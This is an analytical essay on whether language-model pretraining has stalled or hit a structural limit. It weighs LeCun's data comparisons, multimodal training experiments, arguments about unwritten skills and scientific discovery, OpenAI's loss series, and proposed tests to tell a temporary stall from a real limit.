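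In *World Models*, the slides for a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) compared the data a model reads with the data a four-year-old has seen. The data scientist Tho Le (2025) recorded an older version of the calculation in *Model Distillation*.

| Quantity | Older version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the model reads | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text, in bytes | 20 trillion | 90 trillion |
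| Child's waking hours | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Optic nerve fibres | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per second in each fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Total visual data, in bytes | 1,150 trillion | 115 trillion |
| Visual data divided by text | 58 | 1.3 |

LeCun's older comparison gave the child roughly 50 times as much data as the language model, but in the new one the totals are nearly equal, mostly because he cut his estimate of how much data a nerve fibre carries by a factor of ten. With the new figures, a model trained on more than 38 trillion tokens would have taken in more data than the four-year-old, and Qwen3 had already reached 36 trillion in 2025.

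The number of bytes matters less than what they contain. A child who stares at a blank wall for a minute receives 120 million bytes and learns almost nothing, while a physics textbook of a million bytes contains the results of centuries of observation. LeCun accepts that video is redundant. In Le's account, he replies that a system needs redundancy to learn by prediction, since it can guess the next moment only if that moment is related to the last one. That is true, but seeing the same thing again teaches less each time, so counting bytes overstates how much the child learns.

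People born blind receive none of this visual data and still learn to reason and to find their way around a kitchen. Their example undermines the argument based on byte counts, but it doesn't show that physical experience is unnecessary, because they also touch things and move around.

### Predicting consequences instead of pixels

LeCun wants to build world models, which he describes in an interview in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). A world model takes the current state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the state that would follow. A robot could use one to simulate actions until it found a sequence that led to its goal.

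Video is harder to predict than text. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a car might turn left or right, a system that predicts pixels tends to produce a blurred average of the two. LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), instead predicts a simplified description of the next frame, which might include the car's position but leave out the movement of leaves. An encoder learns to produce these descriptions, and another part of the system learns to predict them. The encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every frame the same description, so the training method has to prevent that.

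Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes an early success in which a robot using V-JEPA 2, a Meta model with this design, moved objects it had not seen before on command. But V-JEPA 2 had trained on a million hours of video, about 60 times the hours a four-year-old has been awake. If models mainly lacked visual data, one with this much should come closer to what a child can do. LeCun could answer that watching isn't the same as acting, but that would make his comparison of bytes less important to his case.

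### What text does contain about space and colour

Text contains a lot of information about the physical world, because people write about what they see and do. In 2022, Kenneth Li and others trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that they could work out where the pieces were from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new position. Mostafa Abdou and others found that models trained on text relate colour words to each other in roughly the same way that people perceive the colours to be related. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark recovered the approximate locations of cities from the internal activity of Meta's Llama 2.

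These results refute the claim that text can't teach a model anything about space or colour, but they don't show that it teaches enough. A list of Othello moves determines the position, whereas a written description of a kitchen omits nearly everything a robot would need to know. A model can also fit its data without learning the structure behind it. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy cites work by Keyon Vafa and others in which this often happened.

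### Pretraining with and without images

Researchers can test whether images improve a model's command of language by training two models on the same text, adding images for only one of them, and testing both on text alone. Few have done so, and the controlled comparisons from 2026 used models much smaller than frontier models.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the cleanest comparison in *More Than Seeing*. They trained pairs of models at six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. Both models in each pair trained on 250 billion tokens of plain text and 75 billion tokens of illustrated material, counting the images. One model saw the images, while the other read the same accompanying text with blank padding in place of every image.

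The images made almost no difference to how well the models predicted plain text. At equal size and computation, the losses differed by at most about a tenth of a percent, in no consistent direction. Average scores on 15 language benchmarks were also nearly equal. But the images helped with spatial problems described in words, such as following a route or planning how to stack blocks.

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Spatial score with images | Spatial score with padding |
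|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 325 billion | 15.4% | 15.1% |
| 3 billion | 25 billion | 22.6% | 20.8% |
| 3 billion | 325 billion | 44.3% | 39.9% |

Images added 4.4 points for the largest model, but increasing the model's size from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters added nearly 25 points even without images. The benefit of images varied irregularly with model size. It was 3.6 points at 128 million active parameters but only about 1.2 at the two sizes just below the largest, and there was no gain at one size. During the largest model's training, images helped most consistently with planning, navigation and keeping track of where objects were, and much less consistently with geometry and everyday physical knowledge.

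An earlier study by the same group, *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), also found that adding image data left general language scores about the same and improved spatial reasoning, especially in larger models. But the models trained on images in that study were also trained on extra text that came with the images. That text could have produced some of the gain, which is why the padding in the later experiment matters.

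*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, used more data. It compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with models trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other material. Adding video slightly improved predictions of held-out web text. On a second collection of text, all the mixtures did less well relative to text alone than they had on the first. Adding captioned images gave the worst results on both collections, which the researchers suspect was because captions differ from ordinary web writing.

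Text seems to help models with images more than images help them with text. Tong and colleagues found this in separate experiments, and *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) found that adding up to 200 billion tokens of text to a fixed 50 billion tokens of visual data steadily improved visual understanding. Developers often add vision only after a model has learned from text. In a test of that approach, *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) found that text scores stayed within a point of a text-only control's.

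These results count against the hope that images will make language models better at reasoning in general. They count less against LeCun's view, because his main concern is physical tasks. Another experiment by Tong and colleagues supports him. They trained models to predict what a robot's camera would see after a given movement, and the models did better with equal parts robot data and ordinary video than with the same total amount of robot data alone.

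None of the experiments shows what would happen at the frontier. Wu and colleagues' largest run used about 1% as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training, and they warn that the loss trends they measured may not hold in repeated runs or beyond the range they tested.

### Skills that nobody wrote down

Some knowledge is missing from text because the people who have it can't explain it. Transformer gives the example of a 1970s diagnostic program. Researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The rules left out anything the doctors couldn't put into words. LeCun told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that "much of human knowledge and thought has nothing to do with language". Gamble's investment firm, Zetta, has a stake in AMI Labs.

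A model can learn a skill from examples in text, not only from explanations, as the argument assumes. Suppose hospital records list each patient's temperature, blood count and diagnosis. A model could learn from thousands of these records how doctors reach a diagnosis, even if no doctor had explained it. It would fail where the doctors relied on something they never recorded, such as the smell of a wound. The ideal predictor would therefore have many skills that nobody had described, as long as the evidence and the results appeared in writing.

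The law firm's rule about final drafts is missing from text only because nobody has needed to write it down. A baker's sense of when dough is ready is harder to pass on, because a reader can't learn exactly what to feel for from a word like "elastic". A robot would probably have to learn it by handling dough with a sensor.

DePue's and Ho's proposals to buy more data suit the law firm's problem much better than the baker's. Much office work resembles the law firm's case, so unwritten skills are a weaker argument against language models in offices than in kitchens or operating theatres.

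### Causes without a precedent

Following the philosopher Charles Peirce, Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction, which means working out what follows from a rule; induction, which means finding a rule that fits many observations; and abduction, which means proposing a new cause to explain a surprising observation. He thinks language models are good at deduction and induction, but can't make the creative leap to a cause that language doesn't yet describe.

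Zahavy's test case is Einstein's general theory of relativity. He argues that induction can't explain its discovery, because Newton's theory of gravity made almost no errors to learn from. Its one known failure was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. Training a system to reduce its errors would have done little to move it away from Newton's theory. Deduction can't explain the discovery either, because it starts from premises, and Einstein had to invent new ones.

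Einstein's crucial premise was the equivalence principle, which states that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally. He came to it by imagining that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. Zahavy concludes that a model would need to simulate physical experience in a similar way. A video generator can show a lift falling, but he wants a simulation in which the model can choose to cut the cable and see what happens.

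Zahavy also concedes that a current language model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's physical assumptions from 1915. He thinks such a model might have noticed that Maxwell's equations conflicted with Newton's mechanics, and might have corrected the error that delayed Einstein by two years. He limits his proposal about physical simulation to the physical sciences.

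One case can't show that physical imagination is necessary for discovery, even if Einstein was right about how he came to the idea. The facts he relied on were already in print. Experimenters had shown with great precision that bodies of different mass fall at the same rate. A system that searched physics for unexplained coincidences might have proposed the equivalence principle, along with many worse ideas. It would then have had to recognise which one was worth pursuing, a kind of judgement that Ho also thinks models lack.

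The ideal predictor, if trained only on text up to 1907, would probably give general relativity a very low probability, because the theory was so surprising. Even so, a developer with enough computing power could generate millions of theories and test them. Zahavy points out that the measurement of starlight bending near the Sun, which confirmed the theory, came years later. But astronomers already had precise measurements of Mercury's orbit, and Einstein used them to test his equations in November 1915. It would be hard to find the right theory among so many, and Einstein may have used physical intuition to narrow the search.

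### Learning more from less

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a late 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever says that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". This objection would apply just as much to a model trained on video. He argues that a 15-year-old has encountered only a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply. He also describes a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

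Sutskever considers whether evolution could account for the difference. Animals have needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so children may be born well prepared to learn both. That would help explain why teenagers learn to drive so quickly. He recalls that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had seen little beyond his parents' house. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. People still learn these well, so he infers that they also have a better way of learning.

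LeCun and Sutskever count human experience differently. Educating Silicon estimates that a person encounters about 200 million tokens of language by age 20, so a model trained on 30 trillion tokens has read 150,000 times as much. LeCun also counts what people see, and by that count a child and a model have received similar amounts of data. Training on video could help models learn faster if people learn quickly because of their years of seeing. But if people learn quickly because they have a better learning method, models would need a better method too.

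The evidence from systems that learn from cameras favours Sutskever. V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video without gaining a child's abilities. Waymo's self-driving system has learned to drive, but it needed far more practice than a teenager does. Transformer reports that it has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, and that it still sometimes drives in circles for no apparent reason.

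Comparing a teenager with a model that starts from nothing is somewhat unfair. A pretrained model can learn some tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and those examples are a closer match for the teenager's driving lessons. Sutskever's claim is more persuasive for skills that take months to learn, because a model doesn't normally keep what it learns from a prompt after the conversation ends.

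Sutskever, whose company SSI has raised $3 billion, calls 2012 to 2020 the age of research and 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. Companies liked scaling because they could spend money on it with little risk. He expects that making everything a hundred times larger would change models but not transform them, so he thinks progress again depends on new ideas. One possibility is a better value function, which estimates how well a task is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows immediately that something has gone wrong. Sutskever thinks this would make reinforcement learning more efficient but wouldn't solve the deeper problem of generalisation. He has other ideas that he says he can't discuss freely, so outsiders can't judge them.

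### Unfamiliar games and open mathematics

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests some of what Sutskever and LeCun think models lack. It places a system in small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the games. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best score by a frontier model was 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. The foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July and that GPT-6 Astra, using the foundation's standard harness, reached 62.7% in September.

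This is strong evidence against any claim that current methods can't handle unfamiliar problems. Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the information the model keeps available as it works. It did far better with this help, so many of its failures without it probably came from losing track of earlier steps. But neither score shows how much OpenAI had trained the model on similar games. If Astra needed thousands of games to reach a standard that people reach with far fewer, Sutskever could still be right about how efficiently models learn.

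The result is also relevant to Zahavy's argument. He accepts that older ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, require abduction, but says they lack the physical experimentation that Einstein imagined. ARC-AGI-3 does require experimentation, though with simple patterns on a screen rather than falling bodies.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that the program Lean can check. OpenAI says results without such proofs could contain errors. The manuscripts are impressive evidence of mathematical ability, but proving a conjecture is mostly what Zahavy calls deduction, because people have already supplied the axioms and the goal. A model that invented a new concept and showed why mathematicians should care about it would be a better counterexample. Zahavy's claim about physical simulation doesn't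 cover mathematics.

Like other frontier models, these systems didn't train on text alone, so their success can't show that text would have been enough. Training an otherwise identical version of Astra on text alone would help show whether it is. OpenAI has little commercial reason to do so, because customers want models that can handle images and the small experiments suggest that adding images does little harm to language ability.

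## How to tell a temporary stall from a structural limit

Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's loss series was almost flat from March 2023 to December 2025. Within the next year, OpenAI had a base model with a much lower loss. If it had published the series in December 2025 instead of a year later, many readers would have concluded that pretraining had reached a ceiling.

A chart of loss against date leaves out what the developer put into each model. Two developers could both report a loss of 0.90 three years in a row, even if one used the same chips and text every year and the other increased both tenfold each year. Their charts would be identical, but the first developer has stalled, while the second may have reached a limit.

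Even a curve that bends towards a ceiling may do so only because of the scale on its vertical axis. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of a rival whose chance of beating you in a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. The gains shrink from 23 percentage points to 15, and the next would be 7, so the rival seems to be nearing a limit. On the scale used for chess ratings, which is based on the logarithm of the odds, all three gains are equal. The article argues that equal steps on that scale aren't equal steps in mathematical ability either, and it raises similar objections to the Epoch Capabilities Index and to loss.

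### What each explanation predicts

You can tell a stall from a limit by adding something and seeing what changes. The table gives the expected result for six explanations of a flat curve.

| Explanation | Add computing power | Add new text | Add another kind of data | Add reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few chips | Loss falls | Little change, because the developer can't afford to train on much of it | Little change, for the same reason | Abilities improve, but RL takes chips away from pretraining |
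| Too little new text | Small gains from larger models and repeated text, then none | Loss falls | Little change in loss on text | Abilities improve, mainly where a program can check the answers |
| Irreducible loss | No change | No change | No change, unless it adds context for each prediction | Loss stays flat, but abilities may improve |
| Information missing from text | Loss may fall, but certain failures remain | Loss may fall, but the same failures remain | Those failures become rarer | The failures remain, unless the practice supplies the information |
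| A saturated test | Score stays near the top, but a harder test shows a gain | The same | The same | The same |
| Developer invested elsewhere | Loss falls if the developer uses it for pretraining | Loss falls if the developer trains on it | Depends on whether the developer uses it | Products improve while loss stays flat |

A stall caused by too few chips would look similar to one caused by a decision to invest elsewhere, because in both cases nobody has tried the bigger training run. Only someone with the company's records could tell them apart, and both causes may apply. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI had enough chips for a much larger pretraining run, but only if it gave up much of its other work.

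One shortage can also hide another. In one strict version of the scaling law, only the scarcer input affects the loss. A developer short of both chips and text could then double its chips, see no improvement and wrongly conclude that it had reached a limit.

The six explanations leave out mistakes in the training software. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports that a rounding error initially spoiled the training of GPT-4. Chips calculate each adjustment to the weights by adding up many small numbers, and OpenAI did some of this in a format called FP16, which can't represent every whole number above 2,048. Adding 1 to 2,048 should give 2,049, but FP16 rounds the result back to 2,048. A chip that adds 1 ten thousand times therefore ends up with about a fifth of the right total. (The notes put the sticking point at 1,024, but FP16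 still has every whole number there.)

The notes also describe a fault in mixture-of-experts models. If each expert chooses which tokens to process, its choice about an early token can depend on later ones, so the model gets hints during training that it won't have when people use it. The notes include a rumour that this is why Meta's Llama 4 disappointed.

A fault like this looks much like a structural limit because more chips and more text don't help, but the stall ends when somebody finds the bug. Such a fault would fit gw's account of OpenAI failing to scale up pretraining for two years and then improving quickly. The person whose conversation prompted the notes expects new faults at every larger scale, so a developer could stall several times.

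From 2027, a curve could also be flat on purpose. Anthropic says it has moved its next pretraining run from November to January, but Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new run begin. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also warns that under an industry-wide limit on loss, a developer could make its loss look worse by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training, or by moving some next-token training into the RL stage. The developer would lose almost nothing commercially, because customers don't pay for a low loss. If several companies' losses levelled off just above an agreed limit, the plateau would be poor evidence that pretraining had stopped working.

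### Fitting a floor to OpenAI's flat stretch

In OpenAI's figures as of December 2025, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss between 0.902 and 0.904, while GPT-4.5 had already reached 0.876. An observer might have dismissed GPT-4.5 as an expensive exception, and the simplest estimate of the lowest possible loss would then have been about 0.90.

A more careful observer would leave out the models that share a base model and use GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Suppose each of these took about ten times as much computing power as the one before, in line with the hundredfold increases between whole generations. Under a scaling law, the removable loss above the floor F should then shrink by the same proportion at each step:

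(0.91 − F) / (0.99 − F) = (0.876 − F) / (0.91 − F)

This gives F = 0.85. The removable loss would be 0.139 for GPT-3.5, 0.059 for GPT-4 and 0.025 for GPT-4.5, falling by 58% each time. The exact fit is little evidence for the formula, because a formula with three adjustable constants can fit any three points that level off. The floor is also sensitive to rounding. GPT-4's published loss is "about" 0.91, and values between 0.905 and 0.915 put the floor between 0.83 and 0.86.

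| Model | Loss | Compared with a floor of 0.90 | Compared with a floor of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 0.876 | 0.02 below | 0.03 above |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 0.761 | 0.14 below | 0.09 below |
| Unreleased OpenAI model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 0.17 below | 0.12 below |

Both observers were wrong by a wide margin. The first would not have caught the mistake by checking the fit against held-back data, as Epoch AI does when it compares candidate curves for capability trends. A floor fitted to GPT-4o and o1 predicts o3's loss almost perfectly, but only because OpenAI built o3 on the same base model.

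An observer who rejected the idea of a floor would also have done badly. Cotra and Denain found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026. Extending that rate from GPT-4.5 gives a loss of 0.84 for November 2026, well above the real figure. All these forecasts rest on the mistaken assumption that OpenAI would carry on as before.

The 2026 results refute the claim that OpenAI's models couldn't get better at predicting this code. They also show that the true floor is below 0.732, but not how far below.

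OpenAI's results don't refute the claim that human text is running short, because OpenAI hasn't said what text it used. If it trained on much more human writing, the fall in prediction error would suggest that text had been the missing input. If it trained larger models on the same text, or added synthetic code, the shortage could be as serious as before. The results also don't refute the claim that text leaves something out, since a model could predict OpenAI's code perfectly without learning what dough feels like.

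Anthropic has disclosed more about why its models improved, but not enough to settle this either. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA, pero su IA está avanzando el doble de rápido que el año pasado* reports that METR studied the company from the inside between August and October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's capability score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3. It was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, and its researchers subjectively estimated that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from using AI to develop AI. But Anthropic withheld the breakdown of progress into computing power, data and algorithms, which would show whether text mattered.

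Others explain the acceleration differently. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning RL about a year after OpenAI. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes a passage in which Anthropic, after interviewing the people involved, attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. That model came out months before METR's study, so AI could have contributed more to later ones. Over the next few releases, Anthropic's score should keep rising at roughly the new rate if it adopted a new method late, whereas the rate itself should keep increasing if AI is speeding up its own development.

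### If a second internet appeared tomorrow

Suppose a second internet appears tomorrow, as large and as well written as the first. It covers about the same range of subjects, but different people wrote it and none of it is copied.

With the second internet, a developer short of text could expect a better model from its next training run. Epoch AI puts the distinct usable text on the public web at 60 to 100 trillion tokens, so the second internet might double the stock from 80 trillion to 160 trillion. Under DeepMind's scaling law, this would lower the loss by about 0.009 with the published constants, or by 0.004 with the constants corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues. Both figures are long extrapolations, and in either case the average probability of the right token would rise by less than 1%. Gains would be larger in rare subjects. If twenty documents on the first internet describe a disease,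 there might now be forty, and a model that had learned little about the disease could learn more.

A developer short of chips would benefit much less from a second internet. Training on both internets at the Chinchilla ratio would require a conventional model with 8 trillion parameters and a training run of nearly 8 × 10^27 operations. That is almost 80 times 10^26 operations, a level most Claude models of 2026 stayed below. The developer could still pick better pages from the larger collection.

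If the loss were already irreducible, the second internet would change nothing. It would also do little to supply information missing from text, because the people writing it would have no more reason than we do to describe how dough feels or to write down their law firm's unwritten rule about final drafts.

The thought experiment distinguishes a shortage of text from a gap in what people write. If a model's worst failures disappeared, the developer needed more of the same kind of text, and if they remained, it needed something else. When developers license or scan a large archive that no model has seen, they can try this on a small scale by training one model with the archive and one without it.

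### Tests that would help decide

| Test | Result that suggests a stall | Result that suggests a limit | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot loss against computing power, using one training method | Loss keeps falling as computing power grows | Loss levels off while computing power and text keep growing | Frontier developers |
| Measure bits per byte on fresh prose | The figure falls from one generation to the next | It stays flat for several generations despite larger training runs | Developers, or anyone for open base models |
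| Train two models that differ only in new text | New text helps, so text was the missing input | New text makes no difference, and nor does computing power | Developers at full scale, universities at small scale |
| Train two models that differ only in images | The text-only model catches up as it grows | It remains behind at every size on the same tasks | The same |
| Track failures across several model sizes | They become rarer in larger models | They are equally common at every size | Anyone with access to the models |
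| Test a field left out of training | Results improve as the model practises other fields | Results don't change while practised fields improve | Data suppliers, or evaluators working inside the companies |

The first of these is the plot Raschka wanted. It would be useful only if it kept the training method fixed. Anthropic's loss fell in 2026 although most of its models used less than 10^26 operations, so a chart that mixed old and new methods could make it look as if computing power hardly mattered.

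A developer could instead train small, medium and large models with its 2023 method, then repeat the series with its 2026 method. If loss levelled off as models grew under the old method but kept falling under the new one, the limit came from the old method. People who spoke of a structural limit in 2023 would have been right about the method they knew but wrong about pretraining as a whole. Laboratories probably already have much of this data, since Kaplan says loss helps forecast a model's strength. But small models give a poor estimate of the level at which loss stops falling, so the series would need at least one very large model.

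For the second test, the developer removes the effect of the tokenizer by converting loss into bits per byte:

bits per byte = loss / (0.693 × average bytes per token)

If OpenAI's code averaged 3.5 bytes per token, which is a guess, GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 would be 0.31 bits per byte.

Private letters from the 1990s would be better test prose than fresh news articles, provided that nobody had put them online. No model would have been trained on the letters, whereas news articles would favour models whose training data covers more recent events. OpenAI could run all 13 of its base models on a collection of such letters. If bits per byte on the letters fell as steeply in 2026 as the loss on code did, the improvement was general. If only the loss on code fell, OpenAI may just have used more code in training.

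This test measures how well a model predicts, so it can't show whether the model tells the truth. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers who warn that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy. If most of the letters repeat a popular myth, a good predictor should repeat it too.

Comparisons that change only the data are hard because the effect is small. Under DeepMind's form of the law, going from 15 trillion to 30 trillion distinct tokens should lower the loss by between 0.007 and 0.015. The difference shrinks if the control model is trained on its 15 trillion tokens twice, since a second pass is almost as useful as new text. Two runs with the same setup can also end with slightly different losses by chance, so the developer would have to train several copies of each model, which would be extremely expensive at frontier scale.

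A poor training method can also hide the value of data. In *Arctic-SWE*, the data-software company Snowflake reports finding this with coding agents. Its researchers first checked whether RL could teach a small model 160 programming tasks that it could already solve at least once in four attempts. Two public methods reached about 70% and then got worse, with one collapsing by the eleventh pass. Fixing the method raised the model's score on a larger benchmark from 47.4% to 62.0% without any change to the training data. The researchers then tested better data, which raised the score to 65.0%.

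Someone using either public method might have blamed the tasks or the size of the model. The experiment used a model with only 4 billion parameters and covered RL rather than pretraining, but a developer working at any size should check that its method can learn from the data it has before deciding that it needs more data.

For images, the comparison also needs to give the text-only model something in place of the pictures, such as the blank padding Wu and colleagues used. If the advantage they found on spatial problems disappeared in much larger models, that would mean the text-only model had needed more scale. If it remained, that would support LeCun's view that text leaves out something about physical space.

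Outsiders can now run the failure test on the four Claude models that shared a round of post-training, from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2, because they should differ mainly in the strength of the base model. If Haiku fails a certain kind of task 80% of the time and Fable only 20%, the failure looks like a matter of scale. If all four fail 80% of the time, the cause is something else, which may be an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key.

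The tester can then add the suspected missing information to the prompt, such as the law firm's rule about which draft is final. If the model now succeeds, it lacked that information; otherwise, it has some other problem. On long tasks, the tester should measure success at each step to avoid mistaking repeated failure of the whole task for a limit.

Suitable tasks are also getting harder to find. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents both trends using METR's own evaluations of public models. Any list of persistent failures would need to be replaced regularly, and a task that stays on the list only because nobody has trained on it belongs to the last test in the table.

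That test needs a field in which no laboratory has trained its models. A supplier such as Mercor could build tasks for one profession, refuse to sell them, and try each new model on them. It would lose the income from those tasks, but its customers might pay to know how well their models' skills transfer. Independent evaluators could check that a laboratory hadn't bought similar tasks elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let such evaluators work inside the companies with access much like an employee's.

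Data on the laboratories' own work already provide a rough test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. On OpenAI's real work, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Naam thinks this is because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark.

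We would expect this gap if skills learned on tidy tasks transfer poorly to messy ones. But OpenAI can train on records of its own work, so this isn't a clean test of a field the models haven't trained on, and four or five months is a short period. Task length was also still growing, which counts against a fixed limit.

### How earlier predictions came out

Few people who predicted a limit said what would prove them wrong. Villalobos and colleagues did in 2022, when they forecast that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. The forecast failed that year, when Meta released Llama 3, which Meta had trained on more tokens than the researchers had thought were available.

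Their revised forecast, with a median date of 2028, still stands. Outsiders may not know when it has come true, because the largest laboratories keep the sizes of their training sets secret.

LeCun gave a much simpler test on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it, and that no text explains this. He predicted that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. In 2023, GPT-4 could answer when asked what happens to the object.

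By then the interview was on the web, so a model could have learned the answer from it. But models also answer correctly when the objects and surfaces are changed, which copying wouldn't explain. The test was flawed from the start, because putting the question and its answer into words shows that text can contain them. LeCun's later examples, a teenager learning to drive and a child filling a dishwasher, avoid this flaw. Both remain open challenges, though they concern robots more than chatbots.

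In December 2024, Understanding AI announced the end of pretraining "as we know it". Its evidence was the lack of dramatically better new large models, so the release of one would count against the claim, though it didn't set a formal test.

GPT-4.5, two months later, seemed to confirm the prediction, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview contradicted it in April 2026. The notes on its model card describe a big new base model that hallucinated much less, did far better on tests of factual memory and scored well above the trend on the capabilities index. They add that the index result depends on which benchmarks Anthropic included, since many were already saturated. The prediction can still be partly defended because it was about pretraining "as we know it". If Mythos relied on new methods or synthetic text, the old kind of pretraining may have ended even though the improvement it used to bring has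 continued.

Two newer predictions can be checked in 2027. Naam expects AI to fall far short of forecasts that it will complete tasks that would take a person years. OpenAI's and Google's internal data could confirm or refute this prediction. According to Xataka, METR expected after its study of Anthropic that no bottleneck would hold back development there over the following twelve months, although its researchers changed their minds about this several times.
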